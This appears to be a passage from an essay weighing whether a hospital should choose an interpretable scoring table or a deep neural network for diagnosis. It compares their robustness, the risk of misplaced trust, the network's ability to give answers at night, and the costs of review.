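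The network could be the better choice if it were more accurate on new patients or equipment, but there isn't good evidence that deep networks generally are. Grote reports that image networks are becoming more robust, mainly because developers train them on larger datasets, but medical datasets of that size are hard to collect. A particular network could still be more robust than a particular table. If the hospital tested both on patients from another city and found errors of 6% for the network and 9% for the table, that would be a much better reason to choose the network than any general claim about networks.

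Another advantage of the neural network may be that doctors are less likely to place false confidence in a model they can't read. The apartment-price experiments provide some support for this, but only among laypeople who weren't warned about unusual cases. The hospital could also show busy doctors only the table's score and provide the formula on request. This would keep the benefit of the review and avoid most of the distraction.

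The strongest practical reason for choosing the network is that it can work directly from images and recordings. If the specialists who supply the table's findings are available only during the day, a network that makes the same number of errors could give answers at night. Google's eye-screening network in Thailand was also meant to save specialists' time, though poor images and slow connections hindered this. Yoon and colleagues mention a smartphone app that screens for diabetic eye disease without an internet connection, which would avoid at least the problem of slow connections.

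Expert review costs money too, but probably not enough to determine which model to choose. The Münster review took only four hours, and a short scoring table would take less. The hospital has already paid for its doctor's review. It would need to pay for another whenever engineers retrained the interpretable model, but it would also have to repeat the stress tests whenever the manufacturer updated the neural network.
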